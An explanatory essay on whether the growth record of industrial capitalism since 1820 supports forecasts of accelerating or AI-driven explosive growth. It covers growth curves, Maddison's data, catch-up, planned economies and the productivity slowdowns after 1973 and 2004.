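# Does growth under industrial capitalism support predictions of accelerating economic growth?

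## What would count as accelerating growth?

In the richest countries, output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for more than a century, and most long-range forecasts assume similar growth will continue. A smaller group of forecasters expects the growth rate itself to rise and stay higher, possibly reaching explosive growth, which usually means world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. Both groups cite the history of industrial capitalism, the system of mostly private ownership, markets and mechanised production that spread from Britain after about 1800. Those who expect acceleration point out that growth in this era has been far faster than ever before, so the rate has clearly risen at least once. Their critics point out that growth in the leading economies then stayed near the same rate for generations and has lately slowed.

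The steady and explosive views of growth often rest on different data. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy, traced the steady view to income per person in the leading countries since 1900 and the explosive view to total world output since 10,000 BCE. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), written for the same funder, described the steady view before challenging it. On that view, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less because population growth is slowing, American income per person has grown by 1.7% a year since 1820, and fast growers such as Japan slowed down once they had caught up.

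Most current predictions of acceleration rest on artificial intelligence, and they vary widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several of them with a historical trend of 2.07% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests growth of 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. In another scenario, growth rises linearly for twenty years and then stays at 18%. The paper's low estimate, which draws on the economist Daron Acemoglu, is a total gain of 1.25% over ten years, or 0.12% a year. People who expect AI to have extreme effects don't always predict extreme growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, has said that his main expectation is growth of 5% a year until then.

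Acemoglu's figure describes a change in the level of output. Once the gain is complete, growth returns to its earlier rate, and the economy is a little larger than it would have been. Even a huge change in level need not mean explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers a case in which automation multiplies world output by ten at most, and notes that the increase could take so long that growth never becomes explosive. A tenfold rise over a century is 2.3% a year, and even over a decade it is 26%, still short of the threshold. In the 18% scenario, the growth rate rises and then stays at its new level. Economists call growth super-exponential only when the rate keeps rising.

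How long the faster growth lasts also matters, since an economy recovering from a war or a slump can grow very fast for a year or two. When assigning probabilities to different futures, Davidson required explosive growth to last more than ten years, and a "significant growth increase", a lesser category, to stay above 5% for more than twenty. Both thresholds applied to growth in world output per person, which is a stricter test than growth in total output when population is growing.

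### Whose output, and per what?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Growth figures normally adjust GDP for inflation, so that a rise means more goods and services, not just higher prices. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP. GDP per person, also called income per person, is GDP divided by population, and is a better guide to living standards than total GDP. Total output grows at roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and income per person, so if population grows by 1% and income per person by 2%, total output grows by about 3%.

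Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined labour and capital, where capital means machines, buildings and other durable equipment. Economists usually calculate TFP growth as the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours of work by 1%, and capital earns a third of all income. Capital growth then gets a weight of one third and labour growth a weight of two thirds, so together they explain about 1.7 percentage points of output growth, and TFP growth accounts for the other 1.3. This remainder is used as a measure of technology, although it also includes the effects of better-organised work and anything statisticians failed to measure.

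A frontier economy is one at or near the highest productivity of its time. Researchers often use the United States, or rich countries as a group, to represent the frontier. A frontier economy can grow only through new technology or more inputs. A poorer country can also adopt machines and methods already in use elsewhere, and can grow much faster while it does so, which is called catch-up growth. Economists commonly split the growth of GWP into frontier growth in income per person, catch-up growth and population growth. The split matters here because GWP growth can accelerate even when frontier growth does not.

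In a hypothetical world, a rich region and a poor region produce equal amounts, but the poor region has five times as many people and a fifth of the income per person. Populations are constant and both regions grow at 2% a year. Then the poor region begins to adopt the rich region's technology and grows at 6%. World growth jumps to 4% at once and passes 5% within thirty years, because the faster region makes up a growing share of the total. After about 42 years, the poor region has caught up and world growth falls back to 2%. The GWP figures alone would show decades of acceleration, even though growth at the frontier stayed at 2% throughout.

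Rising population growth can also make economic growth appear to accelerate. If population growth rises from zero to 2% a year while income per person keeps growing at 2%, growth in total output doubles to about 4%. Changes of that size have happened. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, a plain-language companion to Roodman's paper, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

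GWP and income per person at the frontier suit different purposes. Forecasts of explosive growth are about GWP, while frontier income and TFP are more direct measures of whether technology is advancing faster. On one theory of long-run growth, more people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. If growth sped up this way in the past, adjusting for population removes some of what the theory is meant to explain.

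### Three curves

If y is output, its growth rate is g = (dy/dt)/y, the yearly increase as a share of y. Three curves recur in this debate, and they differ in how g changes over time.

In exponential growth, the growth rate g is constant. Output doubles every (ln 2)/g years, or about every 35 years at 2% a year, and the tenth doubling takes as long as the first.

In hyperbolic growth g rises with the size of the economy:

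g = s·y^B, or equivalently dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here s is a constant and B, the scale effect, is how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is zero, the equation is exponential again. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to world population in 1960. As Roodman recounts their reasoning, two populations that each grow at 2% without affecting one another also grow at 2% when counted together, so exponential growth needs no contact between people. But if people copy each other's innovations, the growth rate depends on how many people there are to copy from. Roodman estimates B = 0.55 from twelve thousand years of GWP figures, which means each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

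Extrapolated, this curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Separating the variables and integrating from a starting output y0 gives

y^(−B) = y0^(−B) − s·B·t

The right-hand side falls steadily with time and reaches zero when t = y0^(−B)/(s·B). At that moment y^(−B) is zero, so y is infinite. Since the starting growth rate g0 equals s·y0^B, the waiting time simplifies to 1/(B × g0). With a starting growth rate of 2% and B = 0.55, the wait is 1/(0.55 × 0.02), or about 91 years. Halving either B or the starting growth rate would double the wait.

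The first doubling takes about 29 years, the next 20, then 13, then 9, each about 68% as long as the one before. Infinitely many numbers that shrink by a fixed proportion have a finite sum, in this case 91 years, so the curve doubles infinitely many times within that period.

Double-exponential growth lies between the other two. Its simplest equation is

dy/dt = k·y·log y

which makes g equal to k·log y. Because the logarithm of output then grows exponentially, so does the growth rate, by a constant percentage each year. If g starts at 2% and itself rises by 1% a year (from 2% to 2.02%, not to 3%), it takes about 70 years to reach 4%. Output doubles after 30 years, then after another 23, 19 and 16. These intervals go on shrinking, but more and more slowly, roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and a series of that kind has no finite sum. Infinity never arrives.

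Some economic models produce this curve. Davidson works through one by the economist William Nordhaus, in which machines come to replace labour entirely. Output is then technology times capital, and a fixed share of output goes into building more capital. Capital therefore grows at a rate that depends on the level of technology, and if technology improves by a constant percentage each year, the economy's growth rate rises exponentially. Growth eventually passes any level, including 30%, but doesn't become infinite at any finite date.

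All three curves in the table start at 2% growth. Each cell shows the growth rate in that year, followed by output as a multiple of its starting value.

| Years from start | Exponential | Double-exponential (g rises 1% a year) | Hyperbolic (B = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0%; 1.49 | 2.4%; 1.56 | 2.6%; 1.57 |
| 50 | 2.0%; 2.7 | 3.3%; 3.7 | 4.4%; 4.3 |
| 80 | 2.0%; 5.0 | 4.5%; 11.6 | 16.7%; 47 |
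| 91 | 2.0%; 6.2 | 5.0%; 19 | infinite |

After twenty years, output on the two accelerating curves differs by about 1%, and output on the exponential curve is only about 5% lower. The curves would be hard to tell apart in economic statistics at that point. But growth on the hyperbolic curve passes 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth, after about 85 years, while growth on the double-exponential curve takes about 270 years to reach it.

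### When a curve has an infinite date

In the equation economists usually use, where growth depends on output raised to some power, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that this result comes from the choice of equation and does not hold for rising growth rates in general. The paper is about the capability of AI systems, but the mathematics applies to any quantity whose speed of increase depends on its own size.

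Let dy/dt = f(y), for any function f. At height y the curve climbs at speed f(y), so a small further rise dy takes a time of dy/f(y). Adding up all those small times from the starting height to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dy/f(y), from y0 to ∞

y becomes infinite at a finite date when this integral is finite and f(y) stays above zero as y rises. For exponential growth, the integral grows like log y, which has no limit, so there is no such date. For the hyperbolic equation, the integral is y0^(−B)/(s·B), the same answer as before. For y·log y, the integral grows like log(log y), which is extremely slow but also has no limit, so again there is no such date.

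The border is a fine one. If f(y) is y·(log y)² instead of y·log y, the integral becomes finite and the curve does reach infinity, although it is not a hyperbola. Within the power-law family double-exponential growth cannot occur at all, and Ord grants that in this continuous setting it occupies only a narrow zone between exponential growth and growth with an infinite date. He does offer a way in which it could come about: if y is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of how many there are, the product is y·log y. (He also argues that feedback loops which take some minimum time to complete cannot reach infinity on any schedule.)

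A rising growth rate is therefore not enough to show that a curve is hyperbolic. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the quantity would eventually exceed every exponential but still be finite at every date. His condition also depends on how f behaves out to infinity, which nobody can observe. A century of growth data can support a hyperbola only if we also assume how the economy would grow at sizes it has not yet reached.

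No one in this debate expects infinite output. Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date of infinite population as Friday 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke. The economist Robert Solow objected to growth models of this type because a quantity that passes any bound eventually is very different from one that will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Davidson replies that theories commonly hold only within limits, and that although physical resources would stop the feedback at some point, this doesn't show that they already have. Exponential growth has a milder form of the same weakness, since it too usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. The date at which a model reaches infinity is best read as the latest date by which its equation must have failed.

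The reply is sound but incomplete. In the worked example, growth passes 30% about six years before the date when output becomes infinite, and by then output is nearly 140 times its starting level. A forecaster who uses the curve to predict explosive growth does not need it to hold all the way to infinity, but still has to defend the assumption that it holds across a 140-fold expansion of the economy.

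## How fast have market economies grown since 1820?

Most long-run growth figures go back to the economist Angus Maddison, who collected estimates of national output and converted them to a common currency, correcting for inflation and for price differences between countries. His *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003) gives growth rates for the world, its regions and twenty countries. The Maddison Project, a research group named after him, continues the work, and its newest release runs to 2022, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* (2024). In that release, world income per person rises by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020 (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, *The Maddison Project*, 2024), which is almost a fourteenfold increase, or 1.3% a year on average.

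Growth varied widely around the average from period to period. The table uses Maddison's own rates up to 2001. In Roodman's figures, GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. The figures for income per person after 2000 come from an earlier version of the Maddison Project data, which the economic historians Bolt and van Zanden set out decade by decade. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as reported in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

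| Period | GWP, % a year | World population, % a year | GWP per person, % a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–70 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Maddison |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | Maddison |
| 1913–50 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Maddison |
| 1950–73 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 | Maddison |
| 1973–2001 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Maddison |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7 | about 1.2 (the difference) | 2.5 (to 2016) | Roodman; Bolt and van Zanden |
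| 2025 | 3.5 | – | – | The Korea Times |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1 | – | – | The Korea Times |

Growth in world output sped up until about 1973, apart from a setback in the period of the two world wars and the Depression. It rose from under 1% a year and reached almost 5% in 1950–73, then dropped to about 3%. Growth picked up again after 2000 but stayed far below the post-war rate, and the IMF expects 3.4% in 2027.

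Output per person grew by 2.9% a year between 2000 and 2010, matching its earlier peak rate of 1950–73. Some of that growth may be due to the method, because Bolt and van Zanden adjusted growth rates between 1990 and 2011 to make the series agree with two separate international price comparisons. From 2010 to 2016, mostly outside the adjusted years, growth was 1.8% a year.

The row for 1820–70 is the least reliable. Official statistics didn't cover all of GDP anywhere before 1900, and Bolt and van Zanden rate their own 1820 estimates as moderate in quality for western Europe, East Asia and the settler economies of North America and Australasia, and low everywhere else. China also has a large effect on that row, because Maddison's figures give it a third of world output in 1820 and show its output shrinking over the next fifty years. Without China, the world growth rate rose by about two thirds,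 from about 1.4% a year in 1820–70 to 2.3% in 1870–1913, whereas with China included it more than doubled.

World growth also rose because the fast-growing countries came to produce a larger share of world output. Western Europe and the settler economies produced a quarter of it in 1820 and more than half in 1913.

### How steady was the frontier?

The next table shows growth in income per person for the leading economies and for the countries that later caught up with them or tried to. The rates up to 2001 are Maddison's, and those for 2000–2016 are calculated from the income levels in Bolt and van Zanden.

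| % a year | United States | Britain | Western Europe | Japan | China | India | Former Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–70 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1913–50 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1950–73 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 1973–2001 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
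| 2000–2016 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 5.1 | – |

Britain was the frontier economy for most of the nineteenth century. Bolt and van Zanden now estimate that the United States overtook it in about 1880, rather than in the early 1900s as older estimates had suggested. On their figures, British income per person grew by 1.0% a year from 1820 to 1880, and American income per person grew by about 1.7% a year from 1880 to 2000. The American figure is, if anything, too low, because they reduced American growth between 1908 and 1950 to fit new evidence on the gap between the two countries. The newest release adjusts the British series instead, as Our World in Data explains. Frontier growth was therefore clearly faster in the twentieth century than in the early nineteenth, and most of the increase in the growth rate came before 1914.

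"About 2% a year" is a fair description of growth in the United States from 1870 to 2001, when it averaged 1.9%. A forecast of American income made in 1913 by extending the growth rate since 1870 would have held up well for a century. Compared with Maddison's estimates, it would have been 8% too high in 1950, 6% too low in 1973 and 8% too low in 2001. Growth slowed after 2000, so by 2016 the forecast would have been about 5% too high. The errors were larger during the worst of the Depression and at the peak of wartime production, which these dates miss.

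The same method would have greatly underestimated income in Europe. British income in 2001 was 68% higher than Britain's growth from 1870 to 1913 would have predicted, and income in western Europe as a whole was 74% higher. Davidson also notes that constant growth is less striking in England and western Europe than in the United States. Forecasters usually pick the United States because it became the leader and remained so, and its record may therefore make growth near the frontier look steadier than it usually is.

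The growth of America's total output shows no long-run acceleration. It was 4.2% a year in 1820–70, 3.9% in 1870–1913, 2.8% in 1913–50, 3.9% in 1950–73 and 2.9% in 1973–2001. Income per person grew faster after 1870 than before, but population growth fell from 2.8% a year to 1.1%, which more than offset this. From 1820 to 2001 the American economy became more than 600 times larger, while its growth rate fell. This is some evidence against the idea that growth speeds up with an economy's size, but it doesn't refute it. American firms use ideas from all over the world, so the size of the national economy may be the wrong thing to measure.

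In 1995 the economist Charles Jones used America's steady growth to test theories of what causes growth. Several models popular at the time implied that a permanent rise in some driver of growth, such as the share of output invested or the number of researchers, would permanently raise the growth rate unless something else offset it. Jones found no large, lasting change in American growth, even though research effort and other supposed drivers had risen greatly. He concluded that the data rejected many of these models, especially those based on research.

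More recent data give the same result. Davidson, writing in 2021, reports that over the previous eighty years the number of researchers grew exponentially while income per person grew at a constant rate. Growth might well have slowed if the number of researchers had stayed the same. But the data count against a rule by which doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate, and anyone who forecasts acceleration from such a rule has to explain why it failed in the twentieth century.

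### Where should the record start?

Whether growth has accelerated depends on the starting year. From 1820, world growth rose from 0.9% a year to about 3.5%, and growth in American income per person rose from 1.3% to 1.9% by the end of the twentieth century. From 1870, world growth still rose, from 2.1%, but the American rate was roughly flat. Both rates were highest in the first period after 1950 and have been lower ever since.

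How a long period is divided also affects the apparent trend. The OECD's *The World Economy*, an earlier book by Maddison, puts world growth at 3.9% a year from 1950 to 1998, against 1.6% between 1820 and 1950. Growth fell from almost 5% to about 3% within the later period, so the comparison, though accurate, doesn't show which way growth was moving by 1998.

Doubling times give more support to the idea of acceleration. World income per person almost doubled between 1820 and 1900. The next doubling took about sixty years and the one after that slightly less than forty, as Bolt and van Zanden point out. If income keeps growing at 1.8% a year, as it did in 2010–16, the doubling that began in 2000 will take about 32 years. The intervals can shorten even though income per person grew fastest in the 1960s, because the sixty-year interval includes two world wars and a depression, and the forty-year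 interval combines the fast 1960s with three slower decades.

Some accounts begin thousands of years before 1820. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong, finds that growth fell well behind its long-run accelerating trend during the twentieth century and that the acceleration has reversed in the last fifty years. The longer history makes the recent record look worse for acceleration, because growth since 1973 has fallen short of the rising rates that the earlier trend would predict.

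### What drove the boom of 1950–73?

World growth in 1950–73 was more than twice as fast as in 1870–1913. Maddison's figures for eleven countries and regions can be used to divide each period's growth into three parts. The first is the contribution of population, calculated by holding income per person in each region at its level at the start of the period and letting only population change. The second is the contribution of progress at the frontier, estimated by letting income per person grow everywhere at the American rate. The remainder is catch-up, or falling behind if it is negative.

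| % a year | Population | Growth at the American rate | Catch-up (+) or falling behind (−) | GWP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.0 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 2.1 |
| 1913–50 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 | 1.8 |
| 1950–73 | 1.6 | 2.5 | +0.8 | 4.9 |
| 1973–2001 | 1.1 | 1.9 | +0.1 | 3.1 |

(Population contributes 1.6 points in 1950–73, although the number of people grew by 1.9% a year, because it grew fastest in poor countries, where each extra person added less to world output.)

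Between 1870–1913 and 1950–73, world growth rose by 2.8 percentage points. About 1.5 points came from other countries starting to catch up with the United States instead of falling further behind, so a little over half of the acceleration came from the spread of existing technology. Faster growth in the United States, the leading economy, added only about 0.6 points, or a fifth of the total, and faster population growth added about the same.

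Western Europe and Japan account for more than three quarters of the catch-up in 1950–73. Japanese income per person grew by 8.1% a year and rose from 20% of the American level to 69%. Western European income per person rose from 48% to 68%. Some of this catch-up was recovery from war, since German income per person in 1950 was only 6% above its level in 1913. India and Africa grew more slowly than the United States and fell further behind.

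Catch-up growth had to end, and in both western Europe and Japan it slowed to around 2% a year after 1973, when incomes had reached roughly two thirds of the American level. Western Europe got no closer after that. Bolt and van Zanden attribute part of the remaining gap to Americans' longer working hours and higher employment rate. The end of catch-up in these countries does not fully explain the slowdown, because population growth and American growth fell at about the same time.

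### China and India since 1980

The next major catch-up, in China and India, involved far more people. The two countries had about 37% of the world's population in 2001. Between 1980 and 2016, income per person grew by 5.3% a year in China and 4.0% in India, after decades in which neither had gained much on the United States. China began market reforms in the late 1970s, although the state kept many large firms, and India loosened its controls on business more gradually.

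At first this raised the world average only a little, because both countries were so poor. Without them, GWP would have grown by about 2.6% a year in 1973–2001, compared with 3.1% with them. As they grew richer, their growth affected the average more. Bolt and van Zanden show how much the weighting matters by averaging national growth rates in two ways. Weighted by GDP, average growth in income per person was fastest in the 1960s, at 3.1% a year, and reached 2.9% in 2000–2010. Weighted by population, it was fastest in the 2000s, at 4.2%, compared with 3.5% in the 1960s.

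They see the second result as closer to what economic theory predicts, which is that growth should keep accelerating as the number of people and ideas increases. This seems too generous to the theory, because most of the difference between the two averages comes from large, poor countries adopting methods that richer ones had already developed. In the United States, where further growth depended more on new technology, income per person grew by only 0.7% a year in the same decade. The average person did live in a country that was growing faster than ever before, but that is weak evidence of how fast new ideas were arriving.

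China and India still have plenty of room to catch up. In 2016 Chinese income per person was 24% of the American level, not far above Japan's position in 1950, and India's was 12%. But China's growth is already slowing, from 5.0% in 2025 to an IMF forecast of 4.5% in 2026, according to Emirates 24/7's *IMF upgrades global growth outlook as AI boom offsets energy shock* (2026). The same article gives 7.7% and 7.0% for India. Over the coming decades, growth in these two countries could considerably raise or lower GWP growth, whatever happens at the frontier.

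### Did planned economies grow differently?

GWP also includes economies that were not capitalist. In 1973 the Soviet Union and eastern Europe, where the state owned most firms and planned what they produced, accounted for about 13% of world output. Fast growth after the Second World War did not require a market economy. From 1950 to 1973, income per person grew by 3.3% a year in the Soviet Union and 3.8% in eastern Europe, both faster than in the United States and not far behind western Europe.

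Eastern Europe was poorer than western Europe in 1950 and had more to gain from copying others, so a fairer comparison is with market economies that started from similar incomes. Spain, Portugal and Japan were all at about eastern Europe's level in 1950, and from then until 1973 they grew by 5.6%, 5.5% and 8.1% a year. But markets alone did not guarantee catch-up. Latin America had mostly market economies and started slightly richer than eastern Europe, yet it grew by only 2.6% a year.

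The two systems differed more after 1970. Russian income per person grew by about 1.4% a year in the 1970s and 0.7% in the 1980s, less than in the United States in both decades. In 1990 it was only 30% of the American level. Japan and western Europe had slowed down too, but after getting more than twice as close to the American level. Then the planned economies collapsed, and income per person in the former Soviet Union fell by about a third between 1990 and 2000. The collapse explains only a little of the slowdown in world growth. Leaving out the Soviet Union and eastern Europe raises GWP growth in 1973–2001 from 3.1% to about 3.4% a year, still far below the 4.9% of 1950–73.

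The most successful market economies stand out because they kept growing once they were rich. No planned economy ever reached the frontier, so it is harder to say whether steady growth there depends on markets.

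## Why did growth slow after 1973?

Output per hour of work grew more slowly in the United States in the decades after 1973, but income per person grew almost as fast as it had over the previous century because Americans worked more. Robert Gordon (2014) calculated in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* that output per hour, or labour productivity, grew by 2.36% a year from 1891 to 1972 and by only 1.38% from 1972 to 1996. In the later period, women moved into paid jobs and the large baby-boom generation born between 1946 and 1964 reached working age. Hours of work per head of population rose by 0.57% a year after a long decline, which made up for more than half of the roughly one-percentage-point fall in productivity growth.

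Figures in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) show that Western Europe and the richer economies of East Asia slowed even more.

| Growth in output per hour, % a year | 1950–70 | 1970–96 | 1996–2006 | 2006–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.61 | 1.50 | 2.38 | 0.93 |
| Western Europe | 4.76 | 2.73 | 1.50 | 0.55 |
| Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan | 6.71 | 3.47 | 2.47 | 1.45 |

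Some of the slowdown outside America reflects the end of catch-up growth, but the American slowdown needs a different explanation. An early one was the jump in oil prices in 1973, but oil became cheap again in 1986 and American productivity growth stayed low for almost another decade.

Productivity growth then recovered for about ten years before slowing again. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) reports that output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.7% a year in 1947–73, 1.5% in 1974–94, 2.8% in 1995–2004 and 1.3% in 2005–15. The second slowdown began before the financial crisis of 2008 and reached far beyond America. Productivity growth was slower in 2005–14 than in 1995–2004 in 29 of the 30 countries Syverson compared, and in 25 of them even excluding 2008 and 2009. TFP followed a similar path. *Does the United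 States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) puts the fall in American business TFP growth after 2004 at about 1.25 percentage points a year. Growth in income per person slowed too, now that hours of work had stopped rising.

### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon thinks the fast growth of 1920–70 is what needs explaining. He attributes it to a cluster of inventions from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, including electricity, the internal combustion engine, the telephone, modern chemicals and medicine, and clean running water. Many of the changes they brought could happen only once. Travel sped up from the horse and the sailing ship to the Boeing 707 of 1958, and airliners have hardly become faster since. Most people moved from the country to the city, and heating and air conditioning kept indoor temperatures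 even all year. War and depression delayed the spread of these inventions in Europe and Japan, which helps explain why growth there peaked later.

Roads are a smaller example of a one-time gain. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that building America's Interstate Highway System raised productivity growth substantially in the 1950s and 1960s, after which the effect ran out. A second network would have added much less.

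Tyler Cowen, another American economist, made a similar case in his book *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He argued that America had used up its easy gains, which included free land, the main technological breakthroughs of the same era, and large numbers of clever children whom earlier generations had barely educated. Cowen thought new breakthroughs would eventually end the slow period. Gordon is more doubtful, although he doesn't claim that invention has stopped. His forecast assumes that innovation will continue at its pace since 1972. He also cites evidence that researchers have become less productive, in Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*

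To show how much the older inventions matter, Gordon asks audiences whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or give up running water and indoor toilets. They laugh because the answer is obvious, according to the Bush Center's *Gordon's challenge to growth believers*. But the question proves less than it seems to, because people who keep the water also keep everything else invented before 2002, so it compares thousands of years of invention with about ten. It is also about the total value of an invention, while growth depends on how much is added each year.

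It's hard to test whether the inventions after 1970 were weaker, as Gordon argues, or just took longer to pay off, because nobody has a good way to measure an invention's importance apart from its economic effects. Gordon's account fits the broad timing of the slowdown, but so would a long delay between two waves of innovation.

Gordon's argument is stronger when he works out what very optimistic forecasts require. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has suggested that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it did in the 150 years since the American Civil War. If the foreseeable future means fifty years, and we measure the change by productivity growth, productivity would have to grow by about 6% a year, three times its average since 1865.

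### What happened with computers?

Businesses began to use mainframe computers in the 1960s, and personal computers spread rapidly after 1980, but productivity growth stayed low. In 1987 Robert Solow, the economist who objected to growth models with infinite output, wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this mismatch the Solow paradox.

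The gains from computers arrived in about 1995. Some came from making computers, whose quality improved so quickly that the official price index for information technology fell by 6% a year during the boom. Others came from using them. Retailers, wholesalers and their suppliers used computers to reorganise how goods got from factory to shop, which let them hold less stock and employ fewer people. In offices, word processors and spreadsheets took over retyping and calculation, and electronic catalogues replaced drawers of file cards.

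Byrne and colleagues suggest that firms had made most of the easy improvements by the mid-2000s. The official price index for information technology was falling by only 1% a year, and wholesale and retail trade, which had gained a lot from computers, began to reduce TFP growth. Smartphones and social networks spread quickly in these years without any visible effect on productivity growth. Fernald described the slowdown in an earlier paper as a return to normal after an exceptional decade, and TFP growth after the 2008–09 recession was close to its pace before 1995.

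Gordon attributes the short boom to the narrow reach of the digital revolution. Computers transformed office work in every industry but had less effect on manufacturing, construction, transport, health care and education. He admits that economists don't understand why the gains came in such a short period in the United States but were spread over a longer period elsewhere.

Computers may not explain all of the boom. Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, a short reply to Byrne and colleagues, points out that the boom coincided with the only recent decade of sustained high demand, when firms had good reason to expand. It suggests that strong demand could account for 30% to 50% of the faster growth, but offers no separate estimate to support that range. With only one such episode to study, economists have little chance of separating the effect of demand from that of computers.

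Between 1995 and 2004, productivity grew about 1.3 points a year faster than in the previous two decades, which left output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. That gain was large and probably lasting, but it raised the level of productivity without raising its long-run growth rate.

### Did the statistics miss the gains?

Growth might only seem to have slowed. If statisticians overlook an improvement in quality, they count it as inflation and understate output. They also struggle to measure new goods, and free services such as internet search have no price. If these problems have worsened, some or all of the slowdown could be measurement error.

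Syverson first calculated how large the measurement error would have to be to explain the whole slowdown. If productivity had kept growing as fast as it did in 1995–2004, American GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, which is 15% of GDP or $8,400 a person. New products would have to provide that much uncounted value each year, beyond what the statistics already missed in 2004. He then compared this figure with several kinds of evidence.

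- **Other countries.** If uncounted digital products caused the apparent slowdown, countries that make or use more of them should have slowed more. Syverson found no significant relationship between the size of a country's slowdown and either its broadband use or the share of digital industries in its output.
- **The value of the internet.** Most estimates of what internet access is worth to American consumers, beyond what they pay for it, come to less than $150 billion a year when brought forward to 2015. The largest comes to $842 billion of new value since 2004, still less than a third of the missing output. To reach it, Syverson counted 10.8 hours a day as leisure and valued every hour at the average after-tax wage of $21.90.
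- **Growth in digital industries.** The real output of the industries that make computers, software, media and communications services, after subtracting what they bought from other firms, rose from about $0.85 trillion in 2004 to $1.4 trillion in 2015. It would have had to reach $4.1 trillion to fill the gap.
- **Incomes.** Total measured income in America has exceeded measured output since 2004, as one might expect if firms were paying workers to make things they gave away. But the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the boom, and came from unusually high profits. Wages did not drive it.

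None of these comparisons is conclusive alone, as Syverson says, but they use different data and all support the same conclusion. Cowen also accepted it in *Productivity slowdown or measurement problem?* (2016), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, where he asked whether an undervalued technology sector could explain much of the slowdown and answered "not really".

Byrne and colleagues instead corrected the productivity figures. They found large errors in the prices of computers and communications equipment, some of which had grown worse since 2004. But America made far more of this equipment at home during the 1995–2004 boom, so correcting the prices adds more to growth in those years than in later ones. After all their corrections, including small ones for faster internet access, online shopping and new methods of extracting oil and gas, the slowdown in output per hour was slightly larger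 than in the official figures. Growth had also slowed in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure, such as manufacturing and utilities.

They treated free digital services differently because most of the value comes from the time people spend using them. Similarly, when a parent buys a football and plays with a child, GDP counts the price of the ball but not the value of the game. Even if GDP did count such things, the estimate they discuss of the gains from free digital services would add only about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while growth in output per hour had slowed by about 1.75 points. They accept that productivity may have become a poorer guide to people's welfare if technology now improves leisure faster than work.

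The statistics missed much of the benefit of earlier inventions too. Gordon points out that cars cleared horses and their manure from city streets between 1900 and 1930, and that GDP left out most of this improvement. Later, American statisticians added video recorders and mobile phones to the consumer price index about ten years after they went on sale, when prices had already fallen by around 80%. An official commission in the 1990s estimated that the index missed quality improvements worth at least 0.5% a year. So true growth has probably been faster than measured growth all along, but an error of constant size can't make growth appear to slow.

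This evidence mostly concerns the slowdown after 2004. The slowdown after 1973 is harder to judge, because in the 1970s growth slowed most in industries whose output statisticians measure poorly. Measurement error could explain more of this slowdown than of the later one, although nobody has shown that it does.

### Fewer workers per person

Growth in output per person slowed partly because a smaller share of the population was working. Vollrath (2021), in a presentation of his book *Fully Grown*, gives the following breakdown for the United States.

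| | Growth in GDP per person, % a year |
|---|---|
| Average, 1950–2000 | 2.25 |
| Smaller families and ageing | −0.80 |
| Shift from goods to services | −0.20 |
| Less movement of workers and business between firms | −0.15 |
| Less movement of people between regions | −0.10 |
| Average, 2000–2016 | 1.00 |

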